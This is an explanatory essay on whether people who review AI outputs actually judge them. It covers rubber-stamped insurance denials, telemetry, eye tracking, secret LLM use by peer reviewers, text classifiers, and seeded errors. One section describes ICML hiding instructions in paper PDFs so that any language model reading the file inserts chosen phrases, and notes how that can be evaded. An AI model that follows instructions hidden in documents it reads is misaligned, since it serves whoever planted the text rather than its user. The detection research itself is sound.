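In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PXDX compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it. According to former employees, company doctors signed the resulting denials in batches without seeing patient records. The doctors had the same role as someone who approves an AI's outputs, although PXDX used simple matching rather than AI in the modern sense.

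One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, but two months of full-time work is about 350 hours.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings but didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. When patients sued, the company defended PXDX as a standard review similar to those of other insurers, according to Healthcare Dive.

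A denial can be correct even if no one read the file. Alan Muney, who led the development of the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. A congressional committee chair disagreed, citing a high rate of successful appeals, as reported in Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Those who appeal probably have stronger cases than the rest, so their success rate can't be applied to all the denials.

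Cigna helped set this pace by sending the doctors monthly scorecards of how many PXDX cases they had cleared. Later ProPublica reporting, republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, describes dashboards that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Medical directors complained that they couldn't do a good job that quickly. A very short review can therefore be better evidence about the employer's process than about the reviewer's character.

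The other well-known report, published in April 2024 by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, described an AI system called Lavender that the Israeli military was using to identify people as targets in the war in Gaza (summarized in Fortune, 2024). One source said officers often acted as a "rubber stamp". The source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* adds that officers knew the system misidentified people.

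The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It did not say how long these reviews took, so analysts may have had those instructions and still spent 20 seconds on a target.

This evidence is weaker than the Cigna evidence because the 1.2-second figure came from company documents, while the 20-second figure came from an anonymous source. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, also treats the short reviews as claims. It suggests automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue as likely causes. Records of when officers opened and approved each target, if they exist, could show how long the reviews took.

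### Whether the reviewer opened the evidence

A log of what a reviewer consulted can be more informative than how long they took. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* examined 616 alerts that primary care doctors opened. Doctors went straight to the patient's record after 34% of them. The share was 55% for alerts recommending a medication, 47% for those recommending a test, and 28% for those that only gave information.

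Doctors didn't necessarily ignore the other two thirds. An alert that only gives information may require no action, and a doctor may remember the patient. An employer who wants to use this signal has to decide beforehand which outputs can't be judged without opening the file.

People often don't check an AI's answer against the source, even when they need to. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos with an AI assistant available. For short videos, 7.9% asked the AI and then checked its answer against the video when the AI was helpful, compared with 15.7% when it gave deceptive answers. For long videos, the figures were 9.9% and 13.8%. Some of the others had watched the relevant part first or didn't use the AI, so not all of them were deferring to it.

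Extra time can be a sign that the AI is persuading the reviewer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) showed people an AI's prediction either alone or with explanations written in different styles. Extremely persuasive explanations made people respond much more slowly, even though timing began only after the full explanation had appeared. Accuracy did not improve. People agreed with the AI more when it gave explanations, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

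### Five patterns in mouse and keyboard logs

The most detailed study of reviewer-style telemetry comes from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They recruited 77 people from two universities to do three tasks with a chatbot that gave plausible false information:

- **Ranking:** order 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot defended a wrong order.
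- **Summary:** summarize a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's version could contain 11 planted errors.
- **Trip planning:** collect information for a visit to Copenhagen, with 20 planted errors, such as false admission prices.

Participants had 15 minutes for each attempt. For the summary and the trip, Liu and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors left in the final answer. For the ranking, they measured how much worse a person did with the chatbot than without it. A browser extension logged mouse movement, clicks, scrolling, typing, deleting, copying, pasting, pauses of more than three seconds and window switches. After removing incomplete logs, they had 60 to 70 people per task.

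They cut each log into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network to reduce each window to 64 numbers. Then they grouped similar windows into clusters and examined the clusters with unusually high or low over-reliance, which produced five patterns.

| Behavior | Task | Higher over-reliance | Lower over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | 1–3 times a minute, sometimes with edits |
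| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Not found | Scrolled through the task at the start |
| Returning to the AI's answer | Ranking | 3–4 window switches in 10 seconds | Read the answer, then ranked many items |
| Moving around the page | Summary | Fast scrolling, then a long copy or paste | Precise clicks and small edits |
| Pausing before asking the AI | Ranking | Long pause, then typing and deleting | Not found |

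The last pattern, which covered only nine people, is the most awkward for anyone monitoring reviewers because it looks like careful review in a log. These participants doubted the chatbot, stopped to think and asked it follow-up questions, such as why salt tablets were useful, but then accepted its answer. One reported arguing with the chatbot until "it convinced me".

Liu and colleagues report counts and significance tests but no standard effect sizes, so we can't tell how strongly any pattern predicts over-reliance. The significance tests are also hard to interpret. A 15-minute log contains 891 ten-second windows, each sharing nine seconds with the next, and all of a person's windows have the same over-reliance score. If the tests count windows as separate observations, as they appear to, they make the results look much more certain than a sample of 70 people can justify.

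The patterns haven't been properly tested on new people either. Liu and colleagues set aside some data for testing, but they used it to choose which clusters to keep. They kept a cluster if its average over-reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was within 0.15 of the training average in the test data, and if the two sets of scores didn't differ significantly. They kept 54 of 154 clusters, and 18 of these had significantly high or low over-reliance. Some could have passed by luck, which is the look-elsewhere effect again. A fair test would apply the 18 to people whose data wasn't used to choose them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to build a predictive model.

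The link between pasting and over-reliance may also partly reflect the amount of text people submit. Someone who pastes five paragraphs carries over more planted errors than someone who writes three sentences, even if neither checks anything. Only one of the five patterns appeared in more than one task, so an employer would have to identify the patterns again for its own software.

In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) measured how much of an AI's suggestion reappeared in the writing of 47 people, and found more reuse when the suggestion was a finished response. They had checked the suggestions for accuracy beforehand, and reusing accurate text isn't a mistake, so the overlap measures the AI's influence but isn't evidence that anyone accepted an error.

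### Eye movements and pupils

Eye tracking can show whether somebody looked at the text, and the newest research tries to infer their preference and confidence too. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), people chose between two AI-generated images, much as workers do to produce training data for AI models. The participants' gaze shifted toward the image they would choose about a second before they responded. Unsure participants looked back and forth more often, and the rate of switching predicted confidence with 66% accuracy.

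If the errors are equally common in both directions, a prediction with that accuracy roughly doubles the odds that a person was unsure. That might be useful over hundreds of decisions, but it is weak evidence about any single one. Confidence is also the wrong thing to measure when checking oversight, because an expert who sees the answer immediately and a reviewer who has stopped caring may both look back and forth very little.

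*From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) tested a reading assistant that used eye tracking to work out where people needed help. On average, participants rated the accuracy of its analysis at 5.50, compared with 4.31 for a version without eye tracking. The advantage disappeared on harder paragraphs, where an employer would most want to know whether a reviewer had understood the text. The ratings are also participants' opinions, which nobody checked against a comprehension test.

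*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) linked the accuracy of a music recommender to users' brain activity and changes in pupil size. These measurements may help explain how trust develops, but a reviewer can trust an AI and still check its work, and few employers could justify recording the brain activity of their claims staff.

### Whether time rises with difficulty

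Chess analysts can check whether a player's move times rise with the difficulty of the positions. A similar check could be useful for human review of AI outputs, since a reviewer who is judging the outputs should usually need longer for the hard ones.

The first problem is that harder outputs may also be longer. Suppose an easy output has 300 words and a hard one has 900. A reviewer who reads every word at 300 words a minute and judges nothing takes one minute on the easy output and three on the hard one, so their time triples without any judgment. The analyst therefore has to subtract the reading time. If another reviewer takes 1.5 and 6 minutes, the remaining time is half a minute for the easy output and three minutes for the hard one, which is much more like judgment.

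Next, the analyst needs a measure of difficulty. One option is the typical time that colleagues spend on the same output, but if most of them are deferring to the AI, their times don't show how difficult the output is to review. A better measure is how often people miss errors in that kind of output, based on cases where someone has independently checked the answers. Other factors can still distort the result.

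| Cause | Effect on review times | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An expert handles hard outputs quickly | Compare with the same person's earlier times |
| Fatigue | Times drift during a shift, whatever the difficulty | Compare outputs reviewed at the same hour |
| Interruptions | A phone call makes an easy output look slow | Use medians and leave out idle time |
| Routine cases | A complicated output takes seconds if the reviewer has seen 50 like it | Group outputs by type |

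*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several earlier studies that link harder tasks to more over-reliance on AI. A conscientious reviewer may work through the moderately hard outputs but give up on the hardest, so their review time rises with difficulty and then falls. A single correlation between time and difficulty would hide this pattern.

Sample size is less of an obstacle here than for catch rates, because every output provides data. With 100 outputs, a reviewer whose times were unrelated to difficulty would get a correlation between about −0.2 and 0.2 in 95% of cases, on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0.4 would therefore be unlikely to arise by chance. But nobody appears to have measured this test's error rates on reviewers, so its result is only a reason to look more closely.

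### When people wait out the timer

A minimum review time can hide unread approvals without preventing them. If an employer finds that reviewers are approving outputs in five seconds and locks the approve button for two minutes, reviewers can open an output, look at their phones and approve it unread when the time is up. The logs will then no longer contain the five-second approvals that revealed the problem.

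Employers can keep review time as a private screening tool and attach no bonus or penalty to it, which leaves reviewers little reason to fake it. They can also compare times with results. Suppose 30% of approvals fall below the time floor and reviewers catch 40% of errors. After the employer announces a minimum time, only 2% fall below the floor, but reviewers still catch 41% of errors. The reviewers are almost certainly just waiting before they approve. The most direct remedy is to give reviewers fewer outputs, because a time target doesn't give them enough time to check a 400-item queue.

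### Logging as surveillance

Recording every click and pause is workplace surveillance, even if its purpose is safety. It can make people anxious, and it exposes things unrelated to their judgment, such as a disability that slows their typing.

Amazon's warehouses in France used something close to a minimum time between scans. They flagged employees who scanned two items less than 1.25 seconds apart while storing them, and also recorded when a scanner was idle for more than ten minutes. The French data protection authority fined the company €32 million in December 2023. It found these indicators unlawful under the EU's data protection law, according to *Employee monitoring*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board.

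France's highest administrative court largely disagreed in December 2025. It accepted that the 1.25-second indicator was meant to find storage errors and didn't force anyone to work at a particular speed, as PPC Land, a marketing news site, explains. It also accepted the ten-minute limit because that indicator ignored shorter pauses. But it ruled that Amazon had acted unlawfully by keeping all the indicators for 31 days without showing why it needed them that long. The court cut the fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from an association of European administrative courts.

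By analogy, flagging implausibly fast approvals seems easier to defend than recording every keystroke or eye movement. The flag has a narrow purpose, and the employer can delete the review times soon afterwards. The evidence for the more intrusive signals is also weaker, so the loss of privacy is harder to justify.

Measuring groups instead of individuals avoids much of the intrusion. If 40 reviewers approve 50 outputs each and 600 of the 2,000 approvals are below the floor, the employer knows that about 30% of the outputs went unread, but not who approved them. It can compare shifts or types of output and shorten the worst queues. Reviewers also have less reason to wait out a timer if nobody will discipline them for approving too quickly, though a manager whose bonus depended on the group's figure could still press them to.

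Group figures can also show change over time. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that escape human control. They report that operators review outputs less critically as AI agents prove useful, and argue for monitoring how people respond to the agents as well as what the agents do. If a team's typical review time halves in six months, the reviewers may have become less critical, but practice or better-written outputs could also explain the drop, so somebody should find out why.

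Anonymity prevents the employer from telling whether the 600 fast approvals came from 12 people who read nothing or from 40 people who each skipped 15 outputs. The employer would need to talk to the 12 people in the first case and reduce the workload in the second. An employer could publish the number of fast approvals per person without names, but in a team of five everyone would probably guess whose they were.

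## Detecting reviewers who secretly use an AI model

Some clients want only human judgment, but some of the people they hire secretly pass the work to an AI model. This is the closest counterpart to cheating at chess. The best evidence comes from paid online tasks and from scientific peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers for a journal or conference.

A scientist reviewing a paper can secretly use an AI model in three ways. She might write her own review and ask the model to correct the English, which is polishing. She might ask it whether a proof is sound and then make up her own mind, which is consulting. Or she might upload the paper, ask for a review and submit what comes back. Only this third use is clearly deference, because she has handed over the judgment. A rule can forbid all three, but most detection methods can't tell them apart.

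### Paid summaries and pasted text

In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to summarize the abstracts of medical papers. They collected 46 different summaries and estimated that the workers had used a language model for 33–46% of them.

Their main tool was a text classifier, a program that estimates the probability that a model wrote a given text. They trained it on summaries that people had written for the same task before ChatGPT existed and on summaries by ChatGPT. It correctly classified 99% of the summaries they had held back for testing. With a cut-off of 50%, it labeled 21 of the 46 new summaries as AI-written, and with a cut-off of 98%, it labeled 15. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals for these two estimates of the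 AI-written share together span 20% to 61%.

Veselovsky and colleagues also recorded keystrokes and pasting. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, but pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use, since many had copied phrases from the abstract. The 13 pasted summaries that shared hardly any text with the abstract are better evidence, and the classifier labeled 10 of them as AI-written. It labeled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting, but this is a weak test, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still get all five right about 5% of the time.

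The follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), used a different platform, Prolific, which recruits people for research. About a third of 168 workers appeared to use a model. In a second experiment with 720 workers, an estimated 28% used a model when there were no restrictions, compared with 16% when the researchers explicitly asked them not to and disabled pasting.

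Of 31 workers who had clearly used ChatGPT, for example because they had pasted in parts of its interface, only 11 admitted it. Disabling pasting also removes one of the best clues for identifying people who keep using a model.

A paste record shows that text came from somewhere else, but not from where. An honest worker may paste an answer drafted in a word processor, while a dishonest one can avoid pasting by retyping a model's answer from a phone. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, write that they saw evidently AI-influenced answers in up to 45% of submissions. In their pilot study, however, 45% was the share of participants who copied or pasted anything on one page. Some of the answers were obviously written by a model, but the 45% doesn't measure how many participants used AI.

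Prolific sells a check of this kind, which looks for actions suggesting that a participant got a written answer from elsewhere. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports a false-positive rate of 0.6% and a precision of 98.7%, meaning that 98.7% of flagged answers in its test were real violations. Precision depends on how common violations are. If the check catches 80% of violations and 30% of participants commit one, about 98% of its flags are correct. If only 1% of participants do, about 57% are. At that rate, a flag is a good reason to ask the participant about the answer, but not to refuse to pay them.

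### Agents that take the whole survey

An AI agent can now complete an entire survey without a person. Westwood built one for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). The agent evaded nearly all existing detection methods, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human.

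That result shows what an agent can do when somebody gives it a survey link. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that an agent on a real recruitment platform would also need a credible account history and would have to avoid checks that compare behavior across many surveys. Two of the five writers have worked for or advised Prolific, which has an interest in the answer, but their distinction is sound.

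*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tried to measure how common AI agents are among survey respondents. The researchers recruited 5,200 respondents through 10 platforms and used an automated check of the software environment in which each respondent took the survey. The check flagged 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged respondents' answers looked more like those of traditional scripted bots than those of language models.

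Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the detector's pilot test flagged all 125 surveys completed by five agents and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify this because Prolific hasn't given them the tool. Zero errors in 124 surveys is also consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 2.4%. The main survey gives a tighter limit. The detector flagged at most 1% of respondents on most platforms, so its false-positive rate there can't be much higher than 1%. But all of those flags could be false alarms.

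The detector's performance on agents designed to evade it is unknown, and agents have improved since the test. The study's lead author, Andrew Gordon of Prolific, told Retraction Watch in April 2026 that he wouldn't confidently predict the next couple of months.

People who get some help from a model seem to be much more common than agents. Janet Xu, Simone Zhang and AJ Alvero surveyed around 800 people, and nearly a third of the Prolific users among them reported using language models in some of their survey work, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. That third includes anyone who did it even once, so it doesn't show that a third of answers involve a model.

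### What peer reviewers may do

Reviewers for machine-learning conferences know these models well and have a lot to read. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers in 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rules of computer-science conferences and some journals into four groups that treat the three acts differently.

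| Rule | Polishing | Consulting | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Banned | Banned | CVPR 2026, ECCV 2026 |
| Language help only | Allowed | Banned | CHI, *Nature*, *PNAS* |
| Language and background help | Allowed | Partly allowed | NeurIPS 2025, ACL Rolling Review |
| Disclosure and responsibility | Allowed | Not explicitly banned | ICLR 2026, COLM 2026 |

All of them expect reviewers to form their own judgment rather than hand it over to a model. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose any use of a model and holds them responsible for what it produces.

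In 2026, ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The conservative policy banned it entirely. The permissive policy let reviewers use the models to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to assess the paper's quality or suggest its strengths and weaknesses. ICML did not apply the ban to any reviewer who insisted on the permissive policy.

### Estimating the share of AI-written reviews

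Models overuse certain words, and an analyst can use this to estimate how much of a large collection of reviews they wrote. The inputs are the word frequencies in the collection, in older human reviews and in reviews generated by a model. The output is a single share for the whole collection. For one word, the calculation is:

AI share = (current rate − human rate) / (AI rate − human rate)

Suppose "meticulous" appears in 2% of human reviews and 12% of AI-written ones, and it now appears in 3% of all reviews. The share of reviews written by AI is then (3 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 10%. But only 40% of the reviews that contain the word are AI-written, so most accusations based on it would be false. Combining many words makes the estimate for the group more precise but still doesn't identify the individuals who used AI.

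Weixin Liang and colleagues used a method of this kind on reviews from four conferences in 2023 and 2024. They estimated that models had substantially modified 6.5–16.9% of the text. People also pick up words that models use often, which can inflate such estimates. If human reviewers now used "meticulous" 3% of the time without any help, the 10% estimate in the example would be entirely false.

Text classifiers give a result for each review, so people may want to use them as evidence against individual reviewers. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on reviews whose origin they knew. They took reviews written in 2017 or earlier and had language models polish them, rewrite them from a list of their main points, or review the same papers from scratch. The table shows how often two commercial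 classifiers, Pangram and GPTZero, labeled each kind of review "AI" in the harder test, which used newer models and more varied instructions.

| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A model wrote it from a basic instruction | 97.0% | 96.0% |

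The classifiers are good at recognizing text that a model composed, but their errors on reviews that a model only polished are a serious problem where polishing is allowed. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews, and if every reviewer had polished theirs, a 3% error rate would have produced about 2,250 false accusations. Under a total ban, the problem is missed violations, because Pangram labeled 75% of the polished reviews as human.

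Pangram's perfect score on human reviews may overstate its accuracy, since its training data could have included these old, public reviews. The company reports a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. If that holds for people writing today, a flag is strong evidence that a model wrote some of the text. But several flags for the same person add less evidence than they seem to. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that someone whose natural style resembles a model's would be flagged every time.

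Pangram Labs, the company behind the classifier, announced in 2025 that models had fully generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. Saha and colleagues argue that this probably overstates the violations. Careful polishing can't explain the 21%, because it would produce a figure of only about 3% even if every reviewer did it. But the 21% may include many reviewers who read the paper, noted their criticisms and let a model write them up. That would break ICLR's rules if they didn't disclose it, but they would still have judged the paper themselves.

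The figures for ICML 2026 differ even more. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, which labeled 48% of those for papers under the ban as AI-generated or mixed. In their anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model. The true share could well be higher than 22.5%, because the survey was voluntary and excluded people whom ICML had already caught. But Pangram may also misclassify what people write in 2026.

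Random assignment avoids part of this uncertainty. The organizers randomly assigned one of the two policies to reviewers who accepted either. Among these reviewers, Pangram labeled 52% of reviews under the ban as AI-generated or mixed, compared with 65% under the permissive policy. A classifier that wrongly flags human writing would do so in both groups, so the difference is good evidence that the ban reduced AI use but did not come close to ending it.

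Reviewers in the two randomized groups gave the same papers nearly identical scores, so an organizer couldn't have used the scores to find those who secretly used an AI model.

### Instructions hidden in the papers

To decide which reviewers to punish, ICML used a method based on the work of Rao and colleagues rather than text classifiers. The organizers made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the file and pasted the model's answer into the review form, the phrases would usually appear in the review.

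The organizers chose the phrases at random, so the chance of a false match can be calculated without knowing how people write. Suppose an honest review contains seven of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that both chosen phrases are among them is roughly (7 / 170,000)², or 1 in 590 million. Over the 53,000 reviews written under the ban, the chance of any false match is then about 1 in 11,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) gives the organizers' own figure as 1 in 10,000.

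This is far better than what is possible with chess statistics. The figure accounts for the look-elsewhere effect because it covers all the reviews together, and it doesn't depend on a rating or a model of honest behavior. A person also checked each match in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

The method flagged 795 reviews by 506 people, or 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. ICML deleted those reviews. People who submitted papers often had to serve as reviewers, and if they had broken the ban, ICML rejected their papers too. It rejected 497 papers by 398 such reviewers, which also punished any co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

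Most secret users escaped detection. The 506 people caught were about 4–5% of the reviewers under the ban, but 22.5% admitted using a model in a survey that left out those already caught. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% of surveyed reviewers said they had used a model, but the same test flagged only 2.9% of the reviews. The test misses people who paste in only their own draft for polishing, because the model never receives the hidden instruction. It can also miss people who rewrite the model's review, because rewriting can remove the phrases.

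In ICML's trials shortly before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues had got better results by using a made-up citation at the start of the review as the mark. It appeared in 98.6% of AI-generated reviews, and over 94% of marked reviews kept it after another model had paraphrased them. But those results involved older models and reviewers who weren't looking for a trap. ICML's method became public early in the review period, and several people in Kim and colleagues' survey said it was already obsolete because reviewers and newer models could get around it.

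Survey researchers use a simpler version. Rilla and colleagues hid an instruction in white text on a white background, telling any AI to mention "hazelnut", and 16 participants (1.6%) did. Only 2 of the 16 had low scores on a separate test for bots, so the others may have been humans who pasted the question into a model. Unlike a match on a randomly chosen pair of phrases, a mention of "hazelnut" has an obvious innocent explanation, since a blind participant's screen reader could read the hidden text aloud.

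### Who wrote the words and who made the judgment

A match with ICML's hidden phrases can support a finding that a particular person's review contains text from a model that had read the paper. ICML said it wasn't judging the reviewers' intentions or the quality of their reviews, and under a total ban it didn't need to.

ICML flagged 51 reviewers for more than half of their reviews. *AI's latest casualty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that it's reasonable to suspect these reviewers of outsourcing the thinking to a model. The suspicion is reasonable, but the test doesn't prove it correct, because a reviewer who read every paper, made notes, and then had a model write the review from the notes and the PDF could have produced the same matches.

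The table separates the two questions.

| | The reviewer writes the words | A model writes the words |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer makes the judgment** | An ordinary review | The reviewer's own points, written up by a model |
| **A model makes the judgment** | The model's verdict, retold by the reviewer | The model's review, pasted in |

Word statistics, text classifiers, paste records and hidden phrases all give evidence about who wrote the review, but oversight depends on who judged the paper. A reviewer who asks a model for a verdict and retells it in their own words has handed over the judgment completely, and none of these methods is likely to detect it. A reviewer who struggles with English and has a model write up their own careful notes is much more likely to be caught.

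Polishing can also change the content. Saha and colleagues found that models sometimes added new points when asked only to improve the writing, especially if the user attached the paper or didn't tell the model to preserve the content. A reviewer who accepts these additions without reading them unintentionally lets the model contribute to the judgment.

Consulting a model is even harder to classify, because it's a matter of degree. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 41% of reviewers under the permissive policy had used a model to check technical correctness, which the policy didn't mention, and 15% had used one to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, which it banned. One respondent admitted that they had perhaps been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Of the reviewers who used a model, 83% said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews, but a reviewer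 can sincerely endorse a criticism that they would never have thought of without the model.

Many reviewers of AI outputs write nothing. A claims handler who secretly asks a second model whether to approve a refusal, and then clicks a button, leaves no text to classify or to search for a hidden phrase. The move matching used in chess fits these decisions better. An employer could run the same files through popular models and count how often the handler makes the same mistakes. Agreement would count against the handler. But with only two options, honest handlers will also share many of a model's mistakes. The employer would first have to measure how often this happens.

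## Planted errors and judgments made before seeing the AI's answer

An employer can test whether reviewers notice wrong outputs by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in their queues and counting how many they catch. Review times and word statistics are only indirect signs of judgment, but seeded errors let the employer compare a reviewer's decision with the right one. Airports have tested their X-ray screeners in a similar way for more than twenty years.

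### Fictional threats in real bags

Airport screeners search X-ray images of passengers' bags for bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of such an item to the image of a real bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues write in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that TIP adds a threat to 1–4% of bag images. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the image was a test. If it was, the screener inspects the image again with the fake item removed. If it wasn't, staff search the bag.

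A screener's hit rate is the share of projected threats they detect, and it corresponds to a reviewer's catch rate. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport, and earlier studies reported 80–90%. At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine.

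These rates are meaningful only if the fakes resemble real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 TIP images, and the ratings implied that 34% of TIP images looked wrong. Sometimes the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Such flaws appeared in 65% of images where the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for bags. A screener could therefore score well by learning to recognize bad fakes.

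Buser and colleagues compared TIP with more realistic covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray screeners. They used four years of data from one airport, with about 1.2 million TIP events and 1,184 covert tests. Screeners who did better on TIP also did better on the covert tests. A TIP hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would take a screener from a 79% chance of detection to about 85%.

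Screeners detected an average of 79% of threats in the covert tests, compared with over 90% on TIP in the later years. TIP is therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would find. Results from one airport also may not apply to others. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners.

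A hit rate also doesn't count false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%. Buser and colleagues couldn't correct for this because the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags without a fake, and screeners had rejected many of those for good reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. An employer who plants errors would need to check how many good outputs each reviewer rejects.

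### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making a target rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more, even if nothing else about the task changes. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rarer, people could still tell them from harmless items about as well, but were more inclined to answer that nothing was there.

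Suppose a reviewer gives each output a suspicion score. Good outputs average 0 and wrong ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who rejects everything above 1 catches 84% of the errors and wrongly rejects 16% of the good outputs. If errors become rare and the reviewer raises the cut-off to 1.75, they catch only 60% of the errors and wrongly reject 4% of the good outputs. The reviewer's ability to tell good outputs from wrong ones is the same at both cut-offs.

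Smaller studies in the analysis reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have exaggerated the effect. People may also miss rare targets for another reason. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for rare or common targets and attributed most misses of the rare ones to lapses of attention. Under either explanation, as an AI gets more accurate, its errors become rarer and should be harder for a reviewer to catch.

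Planting errors makes them more common, so it may improve performance as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter among similar shapes. In the first experiment, the letter appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained it and gave feedback after each, the share of trials with a target rose to 25%, and people found more of the targets in the ordinary trials. In a later experiment with two target letters, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

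But the benefit was limited to targets like the planted ones. When people were looking for both T and O and all the planted targets were Ts, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. In an eye-tracking experiment where most of the planted targets were one letter, people looked first at shapes resembling that letter but didn't inspect more shapes overall. By analogy, planting arithmetic mistakes might make reviewers better at finding arithmetic mistakes but no better at noticing missing warnings or invented quotations.

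Seeding can also make people reject too much. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) simulated cancer screening and added enough images with targets to raise their share from 4% to 44%. Compared with having two people read every image, this increased both correct detections and false alarms, with no convincing gain in people's ability to tell images with targets from clear ones. In one experiment, people took 23 seconds rather than 13.5 to decide that an image was clear. Becker and colleagues saw no rise in false alarms, but their task was easier and they planted far fewer targets.

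A short audit can therefore overstate how well people normally perform. If an AI makes errors in 0.5% of its outputs and the employer seeds errors into another 2% for one month, errors become about five times as common. Reviewers might catch 70% of errors that month but 60% during the rest of the year. Continuous seeding avoids this problem, at least for errors that resemble the seeded ones, because the extra vigilance is then part of normal work.

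How well people correct an error can also depend on whether they think a person or an AI made it. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, teachers corrected deliberately wrong scores that were labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. When the score on a student's work was too harsh, the teachers' corrected scores were 22% further from the right one if the original was labeled as an AI's. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. An employer should therefore present planted errors as ordinary AI outputs and include errors in both directions.

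### A dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a large test of how people approve an AI agent's actions. Its programming agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic wanted to replace most of these requests with "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks each command and blocks the dangerous ones.

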